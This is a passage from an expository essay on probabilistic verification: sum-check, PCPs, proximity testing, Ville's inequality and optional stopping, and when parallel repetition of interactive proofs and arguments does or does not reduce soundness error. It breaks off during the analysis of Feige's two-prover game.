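For n variables, with degree at most d in each, the same addition over n rounds gives a soundness error of at most nd/|F|. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues state this classical bound in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* before generalising it. In the example, n = 2 and d = 1. With 50 variables, degree 2 and a field of about 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. The verifier checks 50 short polynomials and evaluates g once, while the prover adds up about 10¹⁵ terms.

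The verifier has to enforce the limit on the degree. Over this field, some polynomial of degree 100 takes the value 1 at 0 and agrees with 3X at the other 100 points. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as the false claim requires. If the verifier accepted this polynomial in round 1, the false claim would turn into a true one with probability 100/101.

### Encoding spreads an error

The fact about polynomials also gives a remedy for the schedule. Write 0 for each requirement that holds and 1 for each that fails, giving a list v₁, …, v₁₀₀₀. Then form the polynomial

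P(X) = v₁ + v₂X + v₃X² + … + v₁₀₀₀X⁹⁹⁹

over a field of 1,000,003 elements. If every requirement holds, P is zero everywhere. If even one fails, P is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 999, so it is zero at no more than 999 of the million or so points. Someone who has the full table of P's values can look at one random entry and find a nonzero number with probability of more than 99.9%. In the original list, one random entry revealed the same conflict with probability 0.1%.

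The table of values is an example of an error-correcting code, a way of rewriting lists so that any two different lists differ in a large share of their entries after rewriting. Freivalds' test also relies on a code. The values of Dr for every possible r encode D, and a single wrong entry of C affects at least half of these values. The verifier looks at one value at random without writing out the rest.

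For the schedule, though, someone has to produce the table. To compute P at a random point, the organiser needs all 1,000 values, which means checking every requirement. If the prover writes the table, the prover can fill it with zeros. A useful proof system therefore has to let the verifier check, by reading only a few entries, that the table is an encoding and that it encodes the right values.

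### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, does exactly this. It is a written proof, so the prover has no chance to react to questions. The PCP theorem, which dates from the early 1990s, covers the class NP. These are the problems in which every true claim has a reasonably short written proof that an efficient verifier can check by reading all of it. The theorem says that such a proof can take a form with the following properties, where n is the length of the claim:

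- The proof's length is at most some fixed power of n.
- The verifier tosses O(log n) coins, meaning at most a constant times log n, and reads a constant number of bits of the proof, however large n is.
- If the claim is true, a correctly written proof always passes.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof contains.

One problem in NP is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The ordinary proof is such a colouring. A verifier who compares the colours at the ends of one random connection can easily miss an error, like the organiser with the schedule, because a false colouring may break the rule at only one connection. In *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*, Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026) use this problem to give what they describe as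 the simplest algebraic proof of the theorem so far. The instructions for the verifier and the honest prover each fit on about a page. Another researcher, Lee, has formalised the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

In constructions like theirs, the verifier uses a low-degree test to check that a table is close to an encoding. The prover supplies a table f, which should contain the values of a low-degree polynomial in several variables. It also supplies a second table, which lists, for each line through the space of inputs, the one-variable polynomial that f should follow along that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and compares the two tables at that point. A genuine low-degree polynomial always passes. Amireddy and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a test that must reject with probability at least 0.0001 whenever f differs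 from every low-degree polynomial in at least 1% of places. This probability is small, but it doesn't shrink as the claim gets longer, so the number of repetitions needed to bring it as close to 1 as one likes doesn't depend on the claim's length.

The verifier must also check the content of the encoding. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)* (Gay and Jeronimo, 2026) deals with claims that some input makes a given logical circuit output "true". The prover encodes the values on the circuit's wires, and the verifier must check that every gate has computed its output correctly. From the encoded values, the verifier can calculate an entry for each gate that is zero if the gate is right. One wrong gate may give only one nonzero entry in this part of the encoding, and random sampling would probably miss it even if all the tables were perfect encodings.

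Their solution is to have the prover supply a few auxiliary tables, which must satisfy certain equations together with the original one. If the equations fail, they fail in a constant fraction of places (one that doesn't shrink as the circuit grows), so sampling detects the failure. If they hold, the gate entries and the corresponding parts of the auxiliary tables together form a word of another code, in which any word with one nonzero entry has a constant fraction of nonzero entries. So a prover with one wrong gate must have either many failed equations or many nonzero entries. The resulting PCP has a soundness error of at most 1/2 and a length of O(n log n) bits, where n is the number of gates and wires in the circuit. Earlier constructions with a constant number of queries had a higher power of log n in their length, and nobody knows yet whether a length proportional to n is possible.

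A verifier can run such a check several times on the same proof, making fresh random choices each time. Because the proof is already fixed, earlier checks can't affect the results of later ones, so their error probabilities multiply. Ten checks with an error of 1/2 give a combined error of 1/1,024, a little under 0.001. Reaching 0.001 took 6,905 spot checks on the schedule, but here ten checks are enough for a claim of any length.

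#### The theorem as a game

Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, give another form of the PCP theorem, in terms of games. A verifier sends one question to each of two cooperating provers, who can't communicate with each other, and accepts or rejects their pair of answers. The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance the provers can achieve. In this form, the theorem is that an efficient procedure turns any logical formula of a standard type into a game whose value is 1 if some assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables satisfies the formula, and at most 0.99 if none does. The number of possible questions is at most a fixed power of the formula's size, and the number of possible answers is constant.

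This version can be compared with the schedule by writing out each prover's answer to every possible question. The two lists of answers form a written proof, and each pair of questions sets a requirement on them. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, any two lists break at least 1% of the requirements, with each pair weighted by how often the verifier would ask it. The procedure thus turns a claim that could have been false in only one place into one that must be false in at least 1% of places.

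If the error is 0.99, 688 random checks of the written lists bring it below 0.001, and the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the formula. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, report that the original proof of the theorem only achieved an error of 1 − ε for some tiny constant ε. Their construction gets the error below any chosen constant while the verifier still makes only two queries. For a formula of size n, the size of the game is at most n(log n)^C, where the constant C depends on the error chosen. The answers come from a larger alphabet, so each query may return more than one bit.

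| Check | Greatest chance that a false claim passes | Independent checks for an error of 0.001 or less |
|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 requirements at random | 0.999 | 6,905 |
| PCP theorem in game form, as written lists | 0.99 | 688 |
| PCP theorem in standard form | 1/2 | 10 |
| Freivalds' test with zeros and ones | 1/2 | 10 |
| Sum-check example over 101 elements | 2/101 | 2 |
| Freivalds' test over 101 elements | 1/101 | 2 |

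### Rejecting only what is far from true

A PCP needs a prover who writes out the encoding. Someone with only the raw list of 1,000 requirements can still use a few spot checks to support the weaker conclusion that not many of them fail. Complexity theorists call this property testing. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) defines a tester as something that should accept objects with a certain property and reject objects that are far from having it, while looking at only a small part of each object. For a list, the distance is usually the fraction of entries that would have to change for the list to have the property. The guarantee does not cover an object that only just lacks the property.

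Suppose 100 random checks of the schedule all pass. If a fraction δ or more of the requirements failed, all 100 checks would pass with probability at most (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰. The claim that fewer than δ of them fail has therefore passed with a severity of at least 1 − (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰.

| Claim | Severity after 100 passes, at least |
|---|---|
| No requirement fails (that is, fewer than 0.1%) | 0.095 |
| Fewer than 1% fail | 0.634 |
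| Fewer than 2% fail | 0.867 |
| Fewer than 5% fail | 0.994 |
| Fewer than 10% fail | 0.99997 |

Mayo treats the water plant the same way, reporting which discrepancies from 150 degrees the data support and which they don't. The 100 passed checks are likewise good evidence that the schedule has few conflicts, but almost no evidence that it has none.

Complexity theorists more often choose one distance beforehand and prove a bound for everything beyond it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines an interactive proof of proximity this way. A prover helps the verifier, which runs in less time than it would take to read the whole input. The bound on false acceptance holds against every prover, however powerful, but only for inputs that are more than a stated distance from the true ones. Some results instead give a bound that varies with distance. *Quantum Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2026) recalls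 a type of PCP of proximity whose soundness error is 1 − Ω(δ) for inputs at distance δ. The chance of rejection is therefore at least some constant times δ, for all δ below a certain limit, so an input with half as many errors may be half as likely to be rejected.

A user may also be content with a claim that is nearly true. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses a "tolerant" definition with two thresholds, one for inputs close enough to accept and a larger one for inputs far enough away to reject. For inputs in between, the verifier may accept or reject. A tolerant test needs a different rule from the one in the table. If 1% of requirements fail and the organiser finds that acceptable, requiring all 100 checks to pass would still reject the schedule 63% of the time, so the organiser would have to allow a few failures.

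That definition lets the measure of distance vary with the problem. This is sensible because the number of wrong entries can fail to show how serious the errors are. Mayo measures discrepancies in degrees, and a larger one means more danger to the ecosystem. But a schedule that puts the keynote speaker in two rooms at once may break only one requirement in 1,000, and a test designed to detect failures of 5% or more will almost always pass it.

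PCPs get around this by combining the two ideas. The low-degree test is a proximity test, so a table with a few wrong entries will often pass it. This does little harm because different encodings are far apart. A slightly damaged table is close to only one of them, and the verifier can recover the intended value at any point by reading other points. Even if a false claim is very nearly true, no encoded proof of it is close to correct. A factory inspector who samples a batch of pills can't use this method, because pills can't be encoded.

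In the exact sum-check protocol, a false claim's chance of passing doesn't depend on how far it is from the truth, because a finite field has no useful notion of two numbers being close. A claimed sum of 90 is as likely to pass as a claimed sum of 4. This is inconvenient for scientific computing and machine learning, where rounding can make an honest prover's numbers differ slightly from the verifier's. Bitan and colleagues therefore let the verifier accept mismatches up to a small tolerance δ. Their bound on the soundness error falls as the claim's error Δ grows relative to δ. Neither party needs to know Δ, which appears only in the analysis. A single accepted run therefore supports many claims of the form "the stated sum is within Δ of the true one", and it tests those with larger Δ more severely, as a single reading does at the water plant.

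The tolerance also lets a dishonest prover cheat by shrinking the discrepancy a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. In the exact protocol, each lie either matches the true value at the random point or leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. Bitan and colleagues show that large reductions in the discrepancy are unlikely, but the guarantee is much weaker than in the exact case. With real numbers, their bound guarantees a rejection rate of at least half only for false sums whose error exceeds the rounding error by a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of variables times the degree. Detecting small discrepancies in large sums therefore requires very high-precision arithmetic.

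## Repeating a test against a single prover

When a verifier checks the same written proof ten times, the errors multiply because the proof cannot change between checks. They also multiply over repeated runs with a single live prover, provided the verifier accepts only if the prover passes every run. The soundness error of k runs is then at most εᵏ, where ε is the soundness error of one run. This bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, and even though it can remember earlier questions or, when the verifier asks many questions at once, plan all its answers together.

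### One run after another

Håstad, Pass and colleagues, in *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, define sequential repetition as starting each run only after the previous one has finished. For a false claim, let Eᵢ be the event that it passes run i. Then

Pr[E₁ and … and Eₖ] = Pr[E₁] × Pr[E₂ | E₁] × … × Pr[Eₖ | E₁, …, Eₖ₋₁] ≤ εᵏ.

The equality holds for any events, but the inequality requires that a false claim pass the next run with probability at most ε after every possible history. This holds because the verifier tosses fresh coins for each run, so earlier runs give the prover no information about them. Any strategy the prover adopts for the next run is therefore one that the single-run bound already covers.

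*Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP* (Damgård and Pfitzmann, 1997) uses a counting version of this argument. If each run has T equally likely sets of random choices, k runs form a tree with T branches at each point. A branch survives if the verifier accepts on it. If at most εT branches survive at each point, at most (εT)ᵏ of the Tᵏ paths survive, a share of εᵏ. A prover who passes all k runs with probability above εᵏ must therefore sometimes reach a state from which it passes the next run with probability above ε. A prover who began a single run in that state would break the single-run bound.

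The runs need not be statistically independent. Suppose Victor's two burgers are the same and Peggy is bluffing. She guesses in the first run and, if she is right, refuses to answer in the second. Her results are strongly dependent, since she never passes both runs, but whatever happened earlier, she has at most an even chance of passing the next run. That premise would fail if one coin toss settled all the runs, and experiments can have a similar problem when one hidden cause makes every repeat pass.

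Physicists use the same premise in Bell experiments, in which separated devices answer randomly chosen questions. If each device's answers depend only on its own question and on information the devices shared beforehand, they can win at most a fixed share of rounds on average. Real devices might also remember earlier rounds, which physicists call the memory loophole. *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities* (2015) addresses this by bounding the chance of winning each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. According to *Bell nonlocality with a single shot* (2020), memory then gives such devices no advantage, and they have the same probability of winning v or more of n rounds as devices that play every round independently.

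### All copies at once

Twenty sequential runs take twenty times as many exchanges as one. Parallel repetition keeps the number of exchanges the same by running all the copies together, but the prover sees every copy's question before answering any. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, point out that a cheating prover can therefore coordinate its answers across copies. The proof for sequential repetition does not apply directly, because the answer in copy 1 may depend on the question in copy 2.

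Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, gives a full proof. He first draws a single run as a tree of possible conversations and assigns each position a value, working backwards from the end:

- A finished conversation has value 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects.
- Where the verifier moves, the value is the average over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.
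- Where the prover moves, the value is the maximum over its possible messages.

The value at the start is the highest probability with which any prover can make the verifier accept. Goldreich handles private coins by treating their disclosure as a final message that the verifier sends after the prover has finished, so the prover can't choose its answers according to coins it hasn't seen.

Take a small example in which the verifier asks question A or question B with equal probability. On A, the prover has one answer that passes with probability 0.6 and another that passes with probability 0.2. On B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. The maxima are 0.6 and 0.4, and their average is 0.5. With two copies there are four equally likely pairs of questions:

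| Questions | Best chance of passing both copies |
|---|---|
| A and A | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| B and A | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| B and B | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The average is 0.25, which is 0.5². Seeing both questions didn't help the prover, because the best answer in each copy didn't depend on the other question.

The general proof shows that the value of a joint position is the product of the values in the separate copies. When the prover moves, it can combine any answer in one copy with any answer in another, so it maximizes the product by maximizing each factor. When the verifier moves, its messages in different copies are independent, so the average of the products is the product of the averages. Applying these two steps from the last move back to the first shows that if a prover's best chance of passing one copy is ε, its best chance of passing all k is exactly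 εᵏ. The copies may concern different false claims, and their errors still multiply.

Goldreich warns against simply assuming that the prover's best strategy is to play each copy separately. This is true for a single prover with unlimited computing power, but not for some protocols with several provers or with provers of limited computing power.

### Room for honest mistakes

An honest prover, or the person checking its answers, may occasionally make a mistake. If a true claim passes each run independently with probability 0.95, it passes all 20 runs with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

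A lower pass mark gives up some protection against false claims but saves most of the true ones. For 20 runs with ε = 1/2, the choices look like this:

| Passes required | True claim accepted | False claim accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | 0.736 | 0.00002 |
| 18 | 0.925 | 0.0002 |
| 17 | 0.984 | 0.0013 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.021 |

With a pass mark of 16, the verifier rejects about one true claim in 400 and accepts at most one false claim in 170. More runs reduce both errors if the pass mark lies between the pass rates for true and false claims. With a pass mark of 73 out of 100, a standard inequality shows that the probability of each error is below 0.00003.

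The number of runs needed depends mainly on the gap between the rates at which true and false claims pass. If true claims passed 51% of the time and false ones 50%, the verifier would need about 54,000 runs to get both error rates down to 1%.

The figures for false claims assume that a prover can do no better than play each copy separately. The coin-toss comparison used earlier for a score of 18 out of 20 proves this for sequential runs. For parallel copies under majority rules, Goldreich conjectures it but proves only a weaker bound. Any chosen set of j copies all pass with probability at most εʲ, so the chance of more than ck passes is at most exp(−2(c − ε)²k) for any fraction c above ε. For 16 passes out of 20, this bound is about 0.027, compared with 0.006 in the table.

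His tree can prove the conjecture if the product of the copies' values p₁, …, pₖ is replaced with H(p₁, …, pₖ), the probability that at least t of k independent events with those probabilities happen. Raising any pᵢ never lowers H, so the prover still does best by giving the best answer in each copy. With the other values fixed, H is linear in pᵢ, so averaging over the verifier's independent messages gives H of the averages. Both steps of the induction therefore hold, and the greatest chance of at least t passes is H(ε, …, ε), the chance of at least t heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Brakerski and colleagues prove the same formula, up to a negligible addition, for suitably encrypted protocols against provers with limited computing power.

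The formula depends on the messages being classical. *Hedging bets with correlated quantum strategies* (Molina and Watrous, 2011) describes a test with quantum messages that a prover can pass with probability at most about 0.85. A prover who treated two copies separately would fail both about 2% of the time. By correlating its quantum answers, it can avoid ever failing both, although its best chance of passing both is still 0.85². A verifier who accepted whenever at least one of two copies passed would therefore always accept this prover. Requiring every copy to pass is still safe, and Goldreich's weaker bound still holds because it uses only the chance that a set of copies all pass.

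### Stopping early

A verifier can also decide as it goes how many runs to make. It keeps a number called the evidence, which starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/ε, and a failure sets it to 0 and ends the test. The verifier accepts once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the greatest chance it will tolerate of accepting a false claim. With ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, the evidence doubles with each pass and has to reach 100. Six passes give 64 and seven give 128, so the verifier accepts after seven.

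For identical runs this adds nothing to the εᵏ bound, which already limits the probability of seven passes in a row to 1/128. It becomes useful when the runs differ. Suppose the verifier has a quick check with an error of 1/2 and a thorough one with an error of 1/10, and chooses between them based on how the conversation is going. Nobody can then calculate the product of the errors in advance, but one quick pass and two thorough ones give evidence of 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, which is enough for δ = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use a rule of this kind for people reviewing AI answers.

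The guarantee comes from an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating the chances of rare events, includes a short proof, which goes as follows for the verifier's evidence:

1. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence stands at M. The next run passes with some probability p ≤ ε, so the expected new evidence is p × M/ε, which is at most M. The expected evidence therefore never rises, whatever has happened so far.
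2. Follow the test until the evidence first reaches 1/δ, or for N runs if it doesn't get there. The expected evidence at that point is at most 1, its starting value.
3. Evidence is never negative. If it reaches 1/δ with probability P, those cases alone contribute at least P/δ to the expected value, so P/δ ≤ 1 and P ≤ δ.
4. The bound is the same for every N, so it also covers a test with no fixed end.

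Markov's inequality, a standard result about averages, applies the same reasoning at a single moment. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as its extension to all times at once. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain Ville's inequality through gambling in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. If someone starts with one dollar, can't borrow, and bets at fair odds, the probability that they ever reach 100 dollars is at most 1/100.

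The actual error may be lower than δ. Here it is at most 1/128 (0.0078), because the evidence jumps from 64 to 128, skipping 100. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) describes an error rate below the stated level as the tradeoff for such a general guarantee.

If the verifier sets the evidence to 0 at the first failure, an honest prover who passes each run with probability 0.95 has only a 70% chance of avoiding this over seven runs. Ramdas and colleagues call this kind of gamble "betting the farm" and recommend never staking everything on one outcome. The verifier can instead multiply the evidence after each run by the ratio of the honest prover's probability of that result to the best liar's, which is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for a pass and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for a failure. For a liar who passes half the time, the average multiplier is (1.9 + 0.1)/2 = 1, and for a weaker liar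 it is lower, so Ville's inequality still applies.

An honest prover now needs eight passes if it makes no mistakes, 11 if it makes one and 15 if it makes two. If the verifier gives up after 20 runs, it accepts true claims 96% of the time and false ones at most 0.6% of the time. It accepts about two thirds of true claims after only eight runs. With the fixed rule of 16 passes in 20, it accepts more true claims, 99.7%, with almost the same error, but it can't accept anything before the sixteenth run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, likewise lists lower power as a drawback of being free to stop at any time.

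### Trying again until the test succeeds

Researchers who stop early often do something that looks similar when they run a significance test, collect more data if the result isn't significant, and test again. In a 2012 survey that Ramdas and colleagues cite, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

Mayo's chapter *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) shows how repeating a test affects the error rate. A researcher tests whether the mean of normally distributed data with a known standard deviation is zero, and repeats the test after every observation. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis.

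| Observations, with a test after each | Chance of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1 |

With no limit on the sample size, the researcher is certain to get a significant result even if the mean is exactly zero, so the result has a severity of zero. Mayo does not object to flexible stopping as such, and notes that statisticians regularly use sequential rules that account for the repeated chances of error.

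Before each run, the verifier fixes how a pass or a failure will change the evidence, so that the expected evidence can't rise if the claim is false. The significance tester has no such constraint. At the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, the data are about 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting mean as under a mean of zero. If the tester had named that alternative in advance, Ville's inequality would have limited the chance of ever seeing a ratio of 6.8 to about 15%. But the tester picks the best-fitting mean after seeing the data, and so is certain to reach 6.8 eventually.

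Mayo acknowledges that such a limit holds for two exact hypotheses named in advance, but objects that testers rarely have only two. The objection doesn't affect the verifier, because the multipliers already allow for the worst case. "The claim is false" covers many pass probabilities, which may change from run to run, but none exceeds ε.

The verifier's evidence also avoids an old dispute about stopping rules. Many Bayesians hold that the reason for stopping doesn't affect what the data mean. *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* quotes the view that a researcher may collect data until "time, money, or patience" runs out. Mayo objects that if the researcher stops only on reaching a favourable result, the chance of reaching one by mistake grows, but the Bayesian assessment of the evidence doesn't change. Under the verifier's rule, the reason for stopping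 doesn't change the evidence from a given set of results, and the chance of accepting a false claim stays at or below δ.

A verifier can still ruin the guarantee by discarding failures. Suppose it demands seven passes in a row but resets the evidence to 1 whenever the prover fails. With ε = 1/2, a false claim then succeeds with probability 1/128 in each attempt, 54% of the time within 100 attempts, and eventually with certainty. In gambling terms, each restart stakes another dollar, so a gambler who has staked 100 dollars and ends up with 128 has multiplied the total stake by only 1.28.

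A verifier can allow retries by requiring eight passes in a row on the first attempt, nine on the second, and so on. The total chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most 1/256 + 1/512 + …, which is 1/128 again. An honest prover who passes 95% of runs will almost certainly succeed eventually. Mayo also mentions that retrying does no harm when someone tries keys until one opens a lock. A key that doesn't fit never turns, so ε is zero and the number of failed attempts makes no difference.

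## When repetition fails to reduce the error

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* gives the example of one that a program can guess with probability 1/36. Showing three such puzzles one after another would lower the chance of guessing them all to 1 in 46,656, but visitors would lose patience, so the site's owner would rather show all three on one page. Goldreich's proof that errors multiply in parallel doesn't settle whether this is as safe, because it concerns provers with unlimited computing power, and a CAPTCHA stops only programs that can't read distorted letters.

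An interactive argument is a protocol whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In *Does parallel repetition lower the error in computationally sound protocols?* (1997), Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor showed that parallel repetition can fail to reduce the error of an argument at all. They remark that people seemed to have taken it for granted that it would work. Parallel repetition can also fail when a verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate, even if their computing power is unlimited.

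### Two safes

Haitner describes the 1997 example with safes, which stand for encrypted messages:

1. The verifier tosses a coin, locks the result (0 or 1) in a safe, and gives the safe to the prover.
2. The prover locks a bit in a different safe and gives that safe to the verifier.
3. The verifier hands over the key to its safe.
4. The prover hands over the key to its own safe. The verifier accepts if the two bits are equal and the safes are different.

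An honest prover has a master key, so it can open the verifier's safe in step 2 and copy the bit. A prover without the master key has to guess, and the soundness error is 1/2. (The encryption must be non-malleable, meaning that nobody can turn an encrypted message into a different one with related contents without reading it.)

Now suppose a prover without the master key faces two verifiers at once. It gives each verifier the other's safe, and when the verifiers hand over their keys, it swaps those too. Each verifier then compares its own bit with the other's. A weak chess player can use the same trick in games by post against two grandmasters, copying each one's moves to the other.

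| The verifiers' bits | Prover guesses 0 both times | Prover swaps the safes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | both accept | both accept |
| 0 and 1 | only the first accepts | both reject |
| 1 and 0 | only the second accepts | both reject |
| 1 and 1 | both reject | both accept |

Each verifier accepts half the time in either column. Swapping makes the passes coincide, so the prover passes both copies with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, even though its chance of passing each copy is unchanged. Two passes at once so guarantee a severity of only 1/2, the same as one pass. Two passes in a row would guarantee 3/4, because the prover has to finish the first run before the second safe exists.

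This is consistent with Goldreich's theorem. A prover with unlimited computing power can break any encryption, so it passes one copy with probability 1 and two copies with probability 1 × 1 = 1. A limited prover can't open the safes itself, but in two parallel copies each verifier supplies a safe and a key that the prover can use on the other verifier's safe.

#### More than two copies

With 20 verifiers, the prover can pair them off and swap within each pair. It then passes all 20 copies with probability at least 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, whereas separate guesses would succeed about once in a million. The error still falls with repetition, but at half the expected rate.

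For each number of copies k, Bellare and colleagues designed a protocol whose error does not fall at all when k copies are run at once. The prover hands over k − 1 safes, and the number of 1s in them must be even if the verifier's bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. A prover who faces k verifiers gives each one the safes of all the others. Everyone accepts if the k bits contain an even number of 1s, which happens half the time. With three verifiers, the prover succeeds on 000, 011, 101 and 110, which are four of the eight possible results.

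In that protocol the messages get longer as k grows, and running more than k copies might still reduce the error. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2007) gives a single protocol for which no practical number of copies makes the error small. The prover chooses the number of safes during the protocol, sends only a short fingerprint of the list, and then uses extra messages to prove that the fingerprint belongs to a valid list. The safes contain numbers from 0 to 16, and a coordinating prover passes every copy if all the verifiers' numbers add up to a multiple of 17. One copy has a soundness error of 3/4. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, the error never drops below 1/17 (about 6%) for any number of copies up to a fixed power of the key length.

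Running copies at once can even increase the error. Pietrzak and Wikström describe a protocol in which the verifier also has a master key and offers to open one safe for the prover, other than the one it has just handed over. The prover must then say what is in the verifier's safe. In a single run the offer is useless, and the error is about 1/2. Ten runs in a row have an error of about 1/1,024. With ten runs at once, the prover asks the first verifier to open the second verifier's safe, the second to open the third's, and so on, with the tenth opening the first's. The prover then knows all ten bits and almost certainly passes every copy.

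### Protocols that parallel repetition does improve

Bellare and colleagues proved that parallel repetition reduces the error exponentially for arguments with at most three messages. The two-safe protocol has four, so the result doesn't cover it. A CAPTCHA has only two messages, a puzzle and an answer, so putting several on one page does reduce the error.

The number of messages matters because of how one proves that repetition reduces the error. Suppose a prover P passes all k copies too often. One can try to use P to build a prover that passes a single copy too often, which would contradict the bound for one copy. The new prover faces one real verifier and plays the other k − 1 verifiers itself. At each step it tries many messages for the pretend verifiers and keeps a set from which P is likely to pass all the copies. To estimate that likelihood, it has to simulate the rest of the conversation,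 including the real verifier's later messages.

In a three-message protocol, the verifier sends only one message, so there is no later verifier message to simulate. If the coins are public, the verifier's later messages are fresh coin tosses, which anyone can imitate. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, point out that a cheating prover gains nothing by taking such messages from another copy, since it could have tossed the coins itself. In the two-safe protocol, however, the verifier later opens its safe, and simulating this step requires knowing what is inside.

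Private coins have opposite effects in two of the examples. The burger test would be worthless if Peggy could see Victor's coin, but the coins hidden in the safes make one copy of the protocol useful for cheating in another. The burger test is safe to run in parallel because its bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

Håstad and colleagues proved that parallel repetition works for public-coin arguments with any reasonable number of messages. Their proof rewinds P to an earlier point and tries again, which is generally impossible if P is a quantum computer, since measuring a quantum state can destroy it. Huang and Kalai avoid this problem by restoring P to a different state that is about as likely to succeed, and by sending it more dummy questions than its memory can hold so that it can't keep track of the real one. For m messages, their bound on the error of k copies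 falls exponentially in k/m², so a protocol with twice as many messages may need four times as many copies.

### Repairing the other protocols

Haitner found that a small change to the verifier makes parallel repetition work for every interactive argument. In each round of an m-round protocol, the modified verifier stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m). This makes a single copy slightly easier to pass, but the verifier still reaches the end at least half the time, so a false claim is at least half as likely to fail as before.

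In the two-safe protocol, m is 2, so the verifier stops with probability 1/4. Consider only the chance of stopping just before it hands over its key. A prover who guesses now passes one copy with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/2) = 5/8, and two copies with probability 25/64, or 0.39. A prover who swaps the safes does worse:

| What the verifiers do | Probability | Chance that both accept |
|---|---|---|
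| Neither stops early | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| Exactly one stops early | 6/16 | 0 |
| Both stop early | 1/16 | 1 |

If only one verifier stops, the other holds a safe whose key never arrives, and the prover can't open it. The prover's total chance of success is 11/32, or 0.34, compared with 0.5 before the change. Haitner's slides give 9/32, which leaves out the case in which both verifiers stop. With ten verifiers and the ten-copy version of the protocol, passing the safes around succeeds about 3% of the time instead of 50%.

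The change also repairs the proof. Because the real verifier might stop at any moment, the new prover can simulate a future in which the verifier stops and sends no more messages. Most of the work is in showing that such futures aren't misleading. Haitner could guarantee only a slow fall in the error. *A Tight Parallel Repetition Theorem for Partially Simulatable Interactive Arguments* (Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia, 2021) considered k copies of an m-round protocol with soundness error ε. It improved the guarantee from about ε^((1−ε)k/m⁴) to about ε^(k/m) and gave a protocol for which no better rate is possible. For ε = 1/2 and four rounds, reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 5,100 copies under the old bound and 40 under the new one, ignoring constant factors.

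#### Encrypted questions

The other general repair, which Chung and Liu introduced in 2010, hides each copy's questions from the prover. The verifier encrypts its messages with homomorphic encryption, which lets the prover compute with them without decrypting them. An honest prover computes its answers in encrypted form and sends them back for the verifier to decrypt. Each verifier has its own keys, so a prover who wants to swap safes has the second verifier's safe encrypted only under the second verifier's key, but the first verifier expects an answer encrypted under its own key.

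The September 2026 result of Brakerski and colleagues uses this encryption. They show that the soundness error of k copies is at most εᵏ plus a negligible term, even against provers with quantum computers. "Negligible" means smaller than any fixed power of 1/n for large n, where n sets the strength of the encryption. Adding copies doesn't reduce this term, which Brakerski and colleagues say is probably unavoidable.

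One difficulty in the proof by Brakerski and colleagues is that passing some copies can make a prover less likely to pass another. Imagine a prover that passes all ten copies 1% of the time and otherwise fails exactly one, chosen at random. It passes any particular copy with probability 0.901. It passes the first nine with probability 0.01 + 0.99/10 = 0.109, but all ten with probability only 0.01. So after passing the first nine, it passes the tenth only about 9% of the time. Brakerski and colleagues handle this case by discarding a copy and starting again with the remaining nine. They can do this because passing nine copies 10.9% of the time is a much better success rate per copy than passing ten 1% of the time.

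### Two provers who cannot communicate

The games in the PCP theorem have two provers, or players, whom the verifier questions separately. The value of such a game is the players' best chance of being accepted, given unlimited computing power.

In 1991, Uriel Feige described a game whose value doesn't change when the players play it twice in parallel. In the version in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013), Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. Each then names a player and a bit. They win if they both name the same player and the bit that player received, so to win, one of them has to guess the other's bit.

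The players win with probability 1/2 if both always name Alice, and Bob always guesses that her bit is 0. To see that they can't do better, fix a strategy and count the winning cases among the four equally likely pairs of bits:

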